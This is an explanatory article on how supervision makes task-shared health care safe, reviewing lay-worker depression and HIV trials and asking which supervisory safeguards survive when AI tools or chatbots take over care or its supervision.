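# When AI takes over delegated care: what happens to the human supervision that made it safe

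## Delegated care and the supervision it depends on

Task-shifting, or task-sharing, means moving a health task from a specialist to someone with less or narrower training. Nurses prescribe HIV drugs that only doctors used to prescribe, villagers with brief training treat children for malaria, and people with no clinical qualification deliver talking therapy for depression. The practice is old. Its best-known official description is in *Task Shifting* (2007), global recommendations that the World Health Organization (WHO) produced with the AIDS programmes of the US government and the United Nations. *Task Shifting* defines the practice as "a process of delegation" in which tasks move, where appropriate, to less specialized health workers. Someone who delegates a task still has a stake in how it goes, and health services have built many systems for supervising delegated work.

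Health systems delegate care because they do not have enough clinicians. WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* puts the world's stock of health workers above 70 million and projects a shortage of 11 million by 2030. ICT&health's *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short* (2026), a trade-press account of a study covering 204 countries and territories, gives a much larger figure of 34 million. The two figures need not agree, because WHO's is a forecast for 2030, while the study compared the current number of doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists with the number needed for moderate universal health coverage. Mental health care is especially scarce. *Supervision of Task-Shared Mental Health Care in Low-Resource Settings* (Kemp, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) reports that three quarters of the people who need treatment for a mental disorder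 in poorer countries never get any.

Much of the delegated work goes to lay health workers, people without a professional health qualification who learn to deliver a defined piece of care. Most are called community health workers. UNICEF's *AI for health* estimates there are 3.8 million of them in 98 countries. African governments promised in 2017 to deploy two million and had deployed 1,005,007, according to ReliefWeb's *Africa Makes Encouraging Progress Towards Community Health Worker Deployment*.

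Community health workers' tasks are deliberately narrow. In Rwanda, they triage, diagnose and treat a short list of common conditions, mostly infectious and mostly in mothers and children. According to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a protocol for a study there, they follow a national decision algorithm, now partly on a smartphone, which includes when to refer patients. In Massachusetts, the charity Partners In Health gave community health workers 25 hours of training over six weeks, covering both technique and emergencies. They then delivered Problem Management Plus, a short psychological treatment that WHO designed for non-specialists. *Advancing mental health equity*, which reports the programme, describes individual supervision by a licensed clinical social worker, weekly at first and later every two weeks, and a monthly group session.

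### What WHO attached to delegation

The definition of task-sharing that Kemp and colleagues use includes supervision. Generalists "receive training and appropriate supervision" from mental health specialists, and then screen, treat or monitor patients. Kemp and colleagues report that WHO's guidelines on the practice say every worker who takes on shifted tasks should regularly receive supportive supervision from people who are competent and know how to supervise. A supportive supervisor looks for problems and stays to help solve them, whereas in an older style of inspection a visiting official fills in a checklist and looks for faults.

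WHO (2018) later applied these principles to programme design in a guideline with fifteen recommendations on community health workers. It lists referral, patient tracing and working with the rest of the primary care team among the core competencies that training should cover. It suggests formal certification for workers who have shown that they meet set standards, partly to protect the public from untrained people who claim to be qualified. For supervision, it calls for enough supervisors to have meaningful and regular contact with workers, training for the supervisors, coaching, and the use of observed practice, performance data and community feedback.

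This advice sounds more confident than the evidence behind it warrants. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence for both certification and supervision as very low, and made both recommendations "conditional", which leaves countries room to adapt them. Its review on supervision found 13 studies, five of them randomized trials. Most reported some benefit, but they seldom compared one way of supervising with another. The review found only four studies on certification, all about how workers perceived it. WHO's expert panel was convinced that supervision mattered but could not say which kind. Policy-makers and programme managers told the panel that direct supervision of care as it happens was less acceptable, and especially less feasible, than most other forms.

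Supervision, then, is continuing oversight of a care provider by someone more qualified or experienced. Put together with the safeguards around it, it comes apart into seven pieces:

- A limited scope of work: the worker treats only certain conditions, up to a certain severity, in a set way.
- A competence check: someone tests the worker's skills before she treats anyone alone.
- Observation and feedback: a supervisor watches or listens to real sessions, and corrects what drifts from the protocol.
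- Case review: worker and supervisor go through current patients, including those who are not improving or have stopped coming.
- Escalation: the worker passes a case beyond her competence to someone qualified to handle it.
- Support for the worker: someone looks after the person who spends her days with other people's distress.
- A named person who answers for the care: patients, families and regulators know whom to ask when it goes wrong.

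A supervisor can look after a dozen workers only if most of what they meet is routine and they know how to handle it. She therefore relies on a scope limit and an entrance test, although neither is oversight in the strict sense. Escalation also depends on observation, because it fails if the worker does not recognise danger, and observation is one of the few ways to find out whether she does.

### Three places for AI

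Software can replace the provider and conduct the session or consultation itself. It can replace the supervisor, so that a lay worker still sees the patient but takes her doubts to the software. Or it can assist either of them, which counts as augmentation as long as a person still does the task and remains responsible for it.

Supervision attracts AI developers because supervisors are scarce too. Kemp and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, managers and clinicians with experience of delegated mental health care. Interviewees said that specialists are generally neither trained nor paid to supervise generalists, and often lack the time. Even in richer settings, supervisors struggle to observe sessions directly and to give feedback while it is still useful. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gives those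 limits as the reason for interest in AI as a supplement to clinical supervision.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an AI tool assists human supervisors or replaces them. Vota (2026), in *What Are Generative AI Solutions for Community Health Workers?*, complains that the field's dominant product is a chatbot meant as an "always-on" supervisor, and names Ethiopia's HEP Assist as an example. But Last Mile Health, the charity that built HEP Assist with the Ethiopian health ministry, describes a service that keeps the human supervisor. In its *AI in service of community health* (2026), a community health worker with a difficult case phones a call centre, where a clinical supervisor consults the AI tool and talks her through the decision. By March 2026 more than 650 workers had used the service, in over 6,700 consultations. The charity reports a "90% resolution rate", meaning that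 the worker got the guidance she asked for, but this doesn't measure whether the guidance was right.

Last Mile Health now plans to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 workers, who will no longer need call agents as intermediaries. Vota's description would then fit, because the clinician would no longer be part of the conversation, even if the software barely changed. Whether a tool assists a supervisor or replaces one therefore depends on how it is deployed. Living Goods, another community health organisation, provides a clearer example of assistance. Bridgespan (2026) reports that it is piloting an app that interprets programme data and helps supervisors prioritise care tasks, to free their time for high-value cases such as difficult pregnancies.

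### One patient, two services

Rosa is a hypothetical 41-year-old who has slept badly and cried most days since she lost her job. In the first version of her story, she finds a service much like the one in Massachusetts and a community health worker called Ana.

Before Ana met any clients, a trainer watched her role-play a session and judged her ready. At their first meeting, Ana takes Rosa through a questionnaire, which includes a question about suicide, to find out whether Rosa's depression is mild enough for her to treat. It is only just mild enough. That week Ana presents the case to her supervisor, a clinical social worker, who asks how Rosa gets to sleep. Ana had not thought to ask, and it turns out that Rosa drinks to get to sleep. In the third week, the supervisor listens to a recording of a session and hears Ana giving advice at a step in the protocol where she is supposed to help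 Rosa find her own solution. She and Ana practise that step again.

In the fourth week Rosa does not turn up. While reviewing open cases, the supervisor asks about her, and Ana visits her at home. Rosa says that she has been counting her tablets. Ana cannot judge how dangerous this is and does not have to, so she phones the supervisor from the doorstep. The supervisor speaks to Rosa within the hour and gets her to a psychiatrist that afternoon. Ana sleeps badly that night, and the next supervision session begins with her. If Rosa had died, her family would have known which clinician and organisation to ask for an explanation.

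Rosa might instead use a general-purpose chatbot on her phone, with no health service behind it. She writes to it at one in the morning, when Ana was never available, and it replies at once, courteously and perhaps with better technique than Ana's. Its developer may have tested the underlying model at length, but nobody has judged it ready to treat depression in someone like Rosa, and nobody has used a questionnaire to check whether she is too ill for it. Her drinking comes up only if she mentions it or the chatbot happens to ask about it. If the conversations become mere reassurance over the weeks, no third party sees them. If she stops writing, nobody notices, because people often stop using apps. If she writes that she has been counting her tablets, the chatbot may well show her the number of a crisis line, and what happens next depends on whether she rings it.

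A second person checked the work at five points in the first version and at none in the second. The trainer did so at Ana's role-play, and the supervisor did so at the case review, the recording, the missed appointment and the call from the doorstep.

The comparison favours the lay service because every part of its supervision works. One academic told Kemp and colleagues about counsellors who came to the office every week for supervision that was not doing much good. *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions*, a 2026 review of East African programmes, found arrangements that ranged from oversight by clinicians to daily peer support, and some studies that did not describe any supervision. In much of the world, Rosa would most likely get no care at all. A second look also helps only if it finds something to correct, and if the software made fewer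 mistakes than Ana, some of those looks would have found nothing.

The two questions are therefore which of the seven parts survive when AI takes over delegated care or its supervision, and whether patients are harmed where a part is lost. The answer to the second depends on how much of the safety of delegated care came from supervision.

### How widely community health programmes use AI

Formal use is still mostly experimental. The researcher Nate Miller keeps a running count of AI tools in community health worker (CHW) programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The latest version, *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs*, lists 44 programmes. Of these, 23 use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, usually to answer workers' questions from a set of guidelines. About 18 are pilots or at an earlier stage. Eleven claim national scale, but several of those turn out to have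 only a single district or a funded plan to expand. In an earlier version of the count, Miller (2025) had moved 12 programmes from "active scaling" to "active pilot" for similar reasons. Around 20 of the 44 operate entirely outside government, which matters for supervision because the public health system usually employs the supervisors and receives the referrals.

O'Donovan, Ballard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Governance, scale, and integration*, a survey of 28 non-governmental organisations that run community health worker programmes in 18 countries. According to a summary by Miller, a co-author, 61% were piloting AI tools and only one reported meaningful integration into a national health system. The paper also warns that tools tend to do poorly where the referral pathways they assume do not exist, and that these failures can go unnoticed when launching a pilot counts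 as success.

Last Mile Health cites a survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries, in which 80% already used AI tools in their daily work. Half had received no training in the tools, or only very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override the software's recommendations. The survey is too small to represent all 3.8 million workers, and the true rate of use could be well below 80%. Even so, there are only a few dozen formal programmes, which suggests that much of the use is informal, with tools that no supervisor chose.

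China has moved faster, and through its public clinics. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that an app from the technology company Ant Group, pairing an AI agent with human doctors, had served more than 5 million residents by mid-August and operates in over 40 cities. One community health centre in Beijing has what it calls an AI family doctor, which monitors chronic illness and forwards high-risk cases to the patient's contracted family doctor. In principle, this keeps both escalation and a named person who is responsible for the care. How well it does so depends on which cases the software flags as high-risk and how the doctor responds.

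About two thirds of the programmes on Miller's list deal with mothers, newborns and children, and none deals with depression or any other mental disorder. The list covers only tools used inside community health worker programmes, so it would miss people with depression who turn to AI on their own, such as someone in Rosa's position who opens a chatbot at one in the morning.

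## What supervision consisted of in the lay health worker trials

Much of the best evidence that delegated care works comes from trials of depression treatment, but the researchers meant quite different things by supervision. In rural Pakistan it was a monthly meeting, while in Harare clinicians checked recordings of the sessions.

### The trials and their results

In the mid-2000s, Pakistan had about 350 psychiatrists, concentrated in its major cities, and no specialist mental health services in the countryside, where two thirds of its people lived. *Cognitive behaviour therapy-based intervention by community health workers for mothers with depression* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which Lady Health Workers treated depressed mothers. These workers are women with a secondary education who each look after about 100 households and mostly provide preventive care for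 mothers and children. The researchers randomized 40 rural areas, 20 to each group. In one group, 40 workers trained in the Thinking Healthy Programme delivered its 16 sessions, based on cognitive behaviour therapy, to 463 women who had major depression in late pregnancy. In the other, workers without that training made the same number of visits to 440 women. Six months after the birth, 77% of the first group no longer had major depression, against 47% of the second. Depression was a secondary outcome. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether treating mothers helps babies grow, and they found no significant difference in the infants' weight or height.

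In the Friendship Bench programme, a lay health worker, usually an older woman from the neighbourhood, takes a patient through problem-solving therapy on a bench outside a clinic in Harare, Zimbabwe. The patient lists her problems, picks one and decides what she can do about it before the next meeting. Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention on Symptoms*, randomized 24 clinics and recruited 573 patients who scored at least 9 out of 14 on a local questionnaire for common mental disorders. Half the clinics offered six sessions on the bench and an optional peer support group. The others offered improved usual care, which included a nurse's assessment, brief counselling, information about mental disorders and medication where needed. After six months, 13.7% of the bench patients had symptoms of depression, compared with 49.9% of the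 others. The trial could not separate the effect of the therapy from that of the peer group, which about two thirds of the bench patients tried.

Two Indian trials tested lay counsellors, one for milder mental illness and the other for more serious illness. *Lay health worker interventions to treat mental health disorders* describes both trials and was published by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which led the research. In MANAS, which covered 24 primary care facilities, counsellors worked within a stepped-care system, where patients who do not respond to simple treatment move to something more intensive. At six months, 65% of their patients with common mental disorders had recovered, against 53% in the control facilities. The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), part of a project called PREMIUM, enrolled 495 adults with moderately severe to severe depression. Those who saw a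 lay counsellor had less severe depression, higher remission and less suicidal behaviour than those who had enhanced usual care alone, and they kept their gains for a year.

All these researchers compared lay workers with some form of usual care, which in most places included no psychotherapy. The SUMMIT trial in North America compared non-specialists with specialists who gave the same treatment. Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*, randomized 1,230 patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The specialists were psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers with at least five years' experience of psychotherapy. The non-specialists were nurses, midwives and doulas (birth companions) who had never provided psychotherapy. Both kinds of provider offered six to eight weekly sessions of behavioural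 activation, which helps patients do more of what they value and avoid less. Some patients met their provider in person and others by video.

SUMMIT was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether care from non-specialists was worse than care from specialists by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Three months after joining, the non-specialists' patients averaged 9.27 on a depression scale from 0 to 30, where higher is worse, and the specialists' patients averaged 8.91, a difference of 0.36 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, went up to 0.86. This was below the margin of 0.89, so the non-specialists' care met the test for non-inferiority.

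They passed narrowly, and the margin had widened since the protocol. Singla, Meltzer-Brody and colleagues (2021) had set it at 10% of the average score in *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*. They expected an average of 7.93, which made the margin 0.79, but scores turned out higher, and 10% of the specialists' average came to 0.89. The main result would have just missed the original margin, although a version adjusted for patients' characteristics, with an upper limit of 0.77, would have just passed. This hardly matters for patients, because research cited by Singla and colleagues puts the smallest clinically important difference on this scale at 1.4 points or more, well above even the upper end of the interval.

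Ian Sanne and colleagues had used a similar design for HIV in *Nurse versus doctor management of HIV-infected patients receiving antiretroviral therapy (CIPRA-SA)* (2010), assigning patients at two South African primary care clinics to monitoring by a nurse or a doctor. HealthDay reports that among the 812 patients, treatment failed in 48% of those monitored by nurses and 44% of those monitored by doctors. Failure was defined broadly and included drug toxicity, and the difference was small enough for nurse monitoring to count as non-inferior. The nurses took over only part of the doctors' job, because a physician had chosen and prescribed every patient's first drugs, as NEJM Clinician notes. Nurses did prescribe in a later South African trial with more than 15,000 patients, and neither survival nor control of the virus suffered, according to Health-e News' *Nurses as effective as doctors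 in treating HIV patients*.

### Training, and tests before the first patient

The lay workers' initial training was short, so a supervisor who met them every week or month was still training them. *Mother-to-mother therapy in India and Pakistan*, which describes a later adaptation of the Lady Health Worker programme, reports that the Lady Health Workers had three days of training and a refresher every month. The lay workers in Harare, who were 53 on average and had about ten years of schooling, trained for nine days. They learned about common mental disorders, counselling, problem-solving therapy and looking after themselves, and then followed a detailed script.

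The non-specialists in SUMMIT had only four days of workshops, one more than the specialists, but they had to pass several tests. Singla and colleagues chose them through an interview that included a role-play with a mock patient. After the workshops, they took a multiple-choice exam and treated an actor while experts scored them. Those who passed spent eight weeks as interns, treating up to two real patients under weekly supervision, and only those who then proved competent treated patients in the trial. The protocol lists distress from failing among the risks to providers.

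The experts scored the role-plays on a competence rating scale, a list of skills with a mark for each. SUMMIT's scale, which came from the one for the Indian HAP trial, has 20 items, each marked from 0 to 4. Some items cover skills specific to the treatment, such as setting a session agenda, and others cover general skills, such as working with the patient and not judging her. The better-known ENACT scale (ENhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic factors) concentrates on skills that matter in any talking therapy.

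A plain checklist records only whether the provider covered each part of a session, while a rating scale also records how well she did it. On a checklist, the step at which Ana gave Rosa advice might well count as done, but a rater would mark it down. Ratings depend on judgement, so they are useful only if different raters agree. SUMMIT's independent raters agreed well, with kappa values between 0.75 and 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

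### Who supervised, and how often

Rahman and colleagues arranged monthly supervision for the workers in both groups, and the research team monitored whether the workers attended their scheduled visits. The researchers called the control condition "enhanced" because Lady Health Workers seldom give such structured and monitored care in ordinary practice. Since workers in both groups had supervisors, having a supervisor cannot by itself explain the difference in recovery between the groups.

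*The Friendship Bench programme* (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015) set out several layers of supervision before the trial in Harare. The immediate supervisors were health promotion officers who already oversaw the lay workers. They had master's degrees in subjects such as public health, and the plan gave them two months' training in common mental disorders. Psychologists and psychiatrists supported these officers. A psychologist or a senior member of the team led group supervision every week. Nobody sat in on the sessions on the bench, but supervisors could listen to the recordings afterwards, and a lay worker who got stuck could ask for help at the clinic or phone the team.

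The team recorded every session and planned for psychologists and psychiatrists to review the recordings with a checklist. Patients typically attended five sessions, the first about an hour long and the rest 30 to 45 minutes. That makes roughly 800 to 1,000 hours of recordings, in a country that had ten psychiatrists. Caseloads were also small, with 24 lay workers planned for the bench, or about 12 patients each, and nearly the same ratio in the Pakistani trial.

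In SUMMIT the supervisors were "clinical leads", expert clinicians who had also run the training. The protocol called for weekly meetings with the non-specialists, but the published results give a range from weekly to "bimonthly". Once a month, supervisor and providers also scored a recorded session together. The specialists could ask a clinical lead for advice and met one another for peer supervision. SUMMIT therefore compared specialists under light oversight with non-specialists under closer oversight, and had no group of non-specialists working without supervision.

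The non-specialists also had higher fidelity, meaning they followed the tested protocol more closely. Singla and colleagues suggest that the non-specialists' structured supervision may explain this, but also that experienced therapists may feel freer to depart from a manual. Fidelity did not correlate with how patients fared.

The HIV trial depended much less on meetings. The clinicians who had trained the staff stayed on call throughout to answer questions from nurses and doctors, according to Pambazuka News' *South Africa* (2010). The rest of the oversight came from measurements, which aidsmap's *Nurse management of ART matches doctor care in South African trial* lists as viral load, counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys, drug side effects, weight and blood pressure. A rising viral load shows that treatment is failing even if the patient feels well and the nurse has noticed nothing.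 Psychotherapy has no such test. The closest equivalent is a questionnaire, which depends on what the patient is willing to disclose.

| Trial | Providers and training | Supervisor and frequency | Check on the work | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Healthy | Lady Health Workers; 3 days, monthly refreshers | Monthly supervision, in both groups | Monitoring of visits by the research team | No route in the published methods |
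| Friendship Bench | Lay health workers; 9 days | Health promotion officers, day to day; weekly group with a psychologist or senior team member | Recordings of all sessions, against a checklist | Supervisor, then psychologist or psychiatrist |
| MANAS and HAP | Lay counsellors; length not in LSHTM's account | "Supervised", no detail | No detail | Stepped care in MANAS |
| SUMMIT | Nurses, midwives, doulas; 4 days, exams, 8-week internship | Expert clinician; weekly in the protocol | Monthly joint scoring of a recording; outside raters for at least 5% of sessions | Expert clinician; referral to other care |
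| HIV care (CIPRA-SA) | Nurses; lectures and national guidelines, as for doctors | Clinicians on call | Blood tests and clinical measurements | Doctor started treatment; advice on call |

The gaps in the Indian row are typical. *The experiences of lay health workers trained in task-shifting psychological interventions* (Shahmalak, Blakemore and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten studies, mostly from South Asia. Two did not identify the supervisors, and almost none reported what form supervision took or what it covered. In the two that did report this, lay workers shared their experiences and got help with difficult cases. The workers were generally satisfied with their training but wanted more robust supervision. Anyone who tries to reproduce such a service, with people or with software, may have to guess how the supervision worked, even though the therapy is described in a manual.

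### How a supervision session runs

*A Supervision Framework for Task-Shared Mental Health Workers* (Rabie, Poudyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full account of the supervision in a Cape Town trial of ImpACT+, a coping programme for women with HIV who have a history of sexual trauma. The providers were nurses and social workers with some relevant experience, so they started with more training than most lay workers. They trained for five weeks and had to pass a mock delivery of the programme before they met a patient.

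Supervision begins after the patient leaves, when the provider marks on a checklist what she covered, what she left out and why. One patient, for example, would not role-play telling someone that she had HIV. The provider marked that part "not complete", wrote down the reason, and later worked out with her supervisor how to approach it.

The supervisor, a clinical psychologist, reads the checklists and listens to about one recording in ten, chosen at random, plus any that a provider asks her to hear. This lets her compare the provider's impression of a session with the session itself. On one recording, she noticed that the provider seemed uncomfortable as a woman talked about her trauma. In her note, the provider had written only that the woman had been very emotional. The supervisor discussed this with the provider and showed her ways to handle strong feelings in later sessions. Providers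 cannot ask for help with habits they have not noticed, and the supervisor would have missed this one if she had relied on the notes alone.

Each week the supervisor also scores providers on a version of ENACT and adds written comments, including praise. She brings the scores and comments to the weekly clinical meeting, usually held as a group, where providers discuss patients without naming them and practise the parts that went badly. She meets a provider separately to discuss a particularly complicated case. When one patient's severe drug or alcohol problem interfered with the programme, the supervisor used the case to teach the whole group. Providers later saw the same problem in other women.

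Some problems need a specialist in the treatment. About four months into the trial, the supervisor noticed that providers were following the manual so closely in follow-up sessions that they seemed to be neglecting their own clinical skills. She arranged a meeting with the programme's developer, where a specialist told the providers to fit those sessions to each woman and not try to cover everything. A system that scored only coverage of the manual would have rated the original sessions highly.

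Supervision also included support for the providers themselves. Once a month, an independent psychologist who did not assess their work held a confidential group session. One provider told the group that she could not stop thinking about work at home, was sleeping badly and seemed disconnected from her family. Others had felt the same, and they talked about what had helped. Providers also phoned or messaged supervisors and one another during the day. When a patient was suicidal, the rules required a second clinical opinion.

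This supervision took three psychologists, in a country with about one for every 100,000 people. Rabie and colleagues acknowledge that many services could not afford it. They suggest that poorer services keep the checklists and monthly written summaries, which are cheap, and add recordings if they have someone to listen to them.

SUMMIT used a monthly exercise to make supervision less dependent on experts. As Singla and colleagues describe it, the provider who conducted a session, two to four of her peers and the clinical lead all score the same recording on the 20-item scale, then compare the peers' scores with the expert's. The group is meant to lead its own supervision as providers become better at rating. Comparing scores shows whether the peers can recognise good and bad work, which matters if they are to take over from the expert. Each provider also regularly listens to other people's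 sessions, which most therapists in ordinary practice never do.

### Where the hard cases went

Lay workers in Harare escalated cases according to fixed criteria as well as their own judgement. According to Chibanda and colleagues, a bench patient who scored 20 or more out of 27 on a standard depression questionnaire went to a clinical psychologist for assessment and continued with the bench sessions. After the third session, the lay worker repeated the 14-point local questionnaire. They also report that a psychiatrist saw the patient if the score had risen by even one point or the patient had thoughts of suicide. Patients who had not improved after six sessions went to the supervisor. If a patient missed a session, the lay worker phoned, and might visit the patient's home if nobody answered.

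A one-point rise on a questionnaire may reflect only a bad morning, so the psychiatrists must have seen some patients who did not need them. The arrangement was generous and probably safe, but it is hard to say how much difference it made. The team did not use the repeat scores for research, and the published results do not include the number of patients who saw a psychiatrist because of them. The results show that 15 bench patients and 34 control patients received hospital-level care and the antidepressant fluoxetine. The researchers could not establish what other treatment referred patients got.

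The other trials involved the qualified person at different points in care. In the HIV trial, a doctor made the first big decision for every patient, and the nurse took over after treatment had begun but still had real decisions to make. The meta-analysis *Non-physician clinician provided HIV treatment results in equivalent outcomes as physician-provided care* includes a South African randomized trial in which nurses were about three times as likely as doctors to change a patient's drugs. Nurses and doctors can make different decisions even when their patients have similar results. SUMMIT trained non-specialists in safety procedures and when to refer patients for further care, and they could bring worrying cases to their regular meeting with the clinical lead.

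Thinking Healthy seems to have had the least formal provision for women who got worse. Rahman and colleagues describe no procedure for this in their methods, though supervisors may well have dealt with such cases informally. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* tested a later digital version of the programme, developed partly because overburdened health systems struggled to maintain the programme's quality and fidelity.

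### Patients the trials left out

Researchers screened the patients before any lay worker met them. The Harare team excluded people who intended to kill themselves, were psychotic or intoxicated, had dementia or end-stage AIDS, or were already in psychiatric care. SUMMIT excluded people with active suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or substance misuse, and those whose baby had died or had severe abnormalities. In Pakistan, psychiatrists diagnosed the women in person, and the researchers excluded those with psychosis or a serious medical condition. The HIV trial took only patients with no active opportunistic infection, according to POZ.

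These trials included people with serious symptoms. SUMMIT's patients improved about equally with either kind of provider, even when their depression was severe. In Harare, 13% of participants had suicidal thoughts at the start, because the team excluded people only if an assessment found suicidal intent. Someone had to tell thoughts from intent before the patient reached the bench. A service that takes anyone who turns up has to make that distinction itself, possibly in the first conversation.

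Some of the exclusions in Harare were more practical. The published tally of reasons lists only six people as "medically unfit" and has no category for suicidal intent or psychosis, but it lists 40 people without a working phone and 61 who refused home visits. A lay worker could not easily have followed up people in these last two groups after a missed session, so the trial provides little evidence of how the bench would work for them.

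### How the trials counted harm

Chibanda and colleagues report no evidence of harm from the Friendship Bench. Their main figure on this is for suicidal thoughts, which 2.3% of bench patients had after six months, compared with 12.3% of the control group. This is encouraging, but it covers only the 91% of participants whom the researchers could interview.

In the Pakistani trial, deaths appear in the flow chart of patients lost to follow-up. By six months, 25 infants had died in the Thinking Healthy group and 15 in the control group. There were 15 miscarriages, abortions and stillbirths in the Thinking Healthy group and 21 in the control group. Chance could explain both differences. The chart also counts mothers who fell seriously ill together with mothers who died, two in one group and three in the other. The depression results exclude these women.

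SUMMIT had the most formal system. Singla and colleagues defined serious adverse events to include psychiatric admission, life-threatening events, the death of mother or baby, and active suicidal or homicidal thoughts. The trial's managers had to report each one within 72 hours to an independent safety board, which could recommend stopping the trial if events clustered in one group. The trial recorded 18 serious events by three months. Six were deaths of a fetus or infant, and most of the rest involved admission to hospital or a threat to life. The rates did not differ significantly between specialists and non-specialists.

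SUMMIT recorded 18 events among 1,230 patients, too few to detect anything but a large difference. None of the events was the death of a mother, but the trial was too small to rule out a low death rate. When an event does not occur in a group, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of people, or about 1 in 200 for the 617 patients assigned to non-specialists. A service that treated 100,000 people could therefore have hundreds of deaths and still be consistent with SUMMIT's result.

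The safety board also judged that none of the 18 events was directly related to the trial or a result of it. That test makes sense for a drug, which can injure people. Talking therapy can do harm less directly, when a provider fails to notice that a patient is in danger and nobody else is looking. If she then comes to harm, her illness is the obvious cause, and a board could reasonably call the event unrelated even if a more experienced provider would have prevented it.

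## How much of the result supervision accounts for

Most trials of lay therapy compared usual care with a complete service, in which the worker had training, a manual, a supervisor and someone to phone. If Rosa recovers with Ana's help, the supervisor may have made the difference, or the protocol may have been enough, or Rosa may mainly have needed someone who came every week and listened. Researchers who test only the complete service can't tell these explanations apart, however many patients they enrol.

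To measure what supervision adds, researchers have to give two groups of workers the same training and protocol and vary only the supervision. Few have done so, partly no doubt because it is hard to justify leaving new counsellors alone with depressed patients. *Implementation outcomes of cognitive behavioural therapy delivered by non-specialists* (Verhey, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 11 studies from poorer countries. In seven of them, researchers credited manuals, training and weekly supervision together for keeping workers close to the protocol, and nobody can now separate the effect of supervision from the rest. The studies that did vary supervision of lay workers mostly changed who supervised them or what tools the supervisor had. Comparisons between supervision and no supervision come mainly from the everyday work of nurses and doctors.

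### Lay supervisors and psychologists in Colombia

*Comparing implementation strategies for training and supervising nonspecialists* (Greene, Castellar and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the right design for talking therapy. The researchers worked with HIAS, a refugee charity, in three communities in and around Barranquilla, Colombia, where many Venezuelan migrants live. The treatment was Group Problem Management Plus, a five-session group version of the WHO programme that Partners In Health used in Massachusetts. The researchers enrolled 128 women whose distress interfered with their daily lives, and randomized 127 after one withdrew.

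Every group had a lay facilitator from the community. In one arm, psychologists trained the facilitators for eight days and then supervised them. When those groups had finished, the psychologists chose three of the seven facilitators for their interest, competence and fidelity, and trained them for five days to train others. These three women then recruited, trained and supervised six new facilitators for the other arm. A clinical psychologist still supervised the three every two weeks to monitor safety.

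By the end of the sessions, depression scores had fallen by 2.2 points out of 27 where psychologists supervised the facilitators and by 2.4 points where lay supervisors did. Facilitators with lay supervisors covered 78% of the session content, compared with 64% for those with psychologists. The lay-supervised arm also cost less, at $26,608 against $40,785, and the saving on staff was larger than this total difference.

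The trial can't show that lay supervisors save money, even though their arm was cheaper overall. Women in that arm had to wait three months before their groups began, and many of the study's participants moved away or became unreachable while it was running. Only 42% of the women in the lay arm came to any session, compared with 85% in the other arm, and 24% (14 of 59) completed the course, compared with 69% (47 of 68). The lay arm therefore cost about $1,900 for each woman who completed the course, and the other arm about $870. The wait probably explains most of the difference in attendance, so these figures are not much of an argument against lay supervisors. Greene and colleagues say the question of cost needs larger trials.

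The higher fidelity in the lay-supervised arm is also weaker evidence of better supervision than it looks. Either a clinical supervisor or a lay trainer filled in the checklist, so psychologists may have marked one arm and lay trainers the other. If so, lenient marking could explain the gap. With so few women attending, the later groups may also have been smaller and easier to run as planned. Facilitators in the psychologists' arm were rated somewhat higher for their skill at handling a group, although that difference could be chance. The lay supervisors could still have been better at teaching the sessions because they had recently led them.

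A more serious problem is that the treatment itself had no clear effect. Improvement did not differ significantly between the women who had gone first and those still waiting. If the groups did little for anybody, they would do equally little under any supervisor. The sample was also too small to rule out anything but a big difference between the arms.

Neither arm had a serious adverse event, but by the rule of three, finding none among 59 women is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 20. The trial is therefore weak evidence that lay supervision is safe, and it is no evidence about lay supervision without a psychologist. It does show that lay people can take over the training and weekly supervision without an obvious fall in quality, at least while a psychologist checks on them.

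### Supervision and everyday clinical practice

Much more research exists on whether supervision gets health workers to treat patients correctly. *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2018) reviews 337 studies from 64 low- and middle-income countries. For each study, it calculates how much more workers improved than a control group did. If supervised clinics go from treating 40% of patients correctly to 60%, while control clinics go from 40% to 45%, the effect is 15 percentage points. *Best practices for designing interventions to improve health worker performance* (Rowe, Roma and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reanalyses the data.

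| Strategy | Median effect in the 2018 review, in points (number of comparisons) | Median effect in the 2026 reanalysis, in points (number of comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | 14.8 (16) | 11.2 (20) |
| Training alone | 10.3 (78) | 9.7 (78) |
| Supervision and training | 18.0 (26) | 10.5 (27) |
| Group problem-solving alone | 28.0 (12) | 27.2 (15) |
| Training alone, lay workers | 2.4 (4) | 2.4 (4) |

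All but the last row concern professionals, mostly in clinics. Supervision alone helped them about as much as training did. In the 2018 review, combining the two seemed to help more than either alone, but there were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and the advantage disappeared in the reanalysis. Results also varied widely around the medians. In the 2018 review, the middle half of the results for supervision alone ran from 6 to 25 points, and in at least one study supervised workers did worse than the controls.

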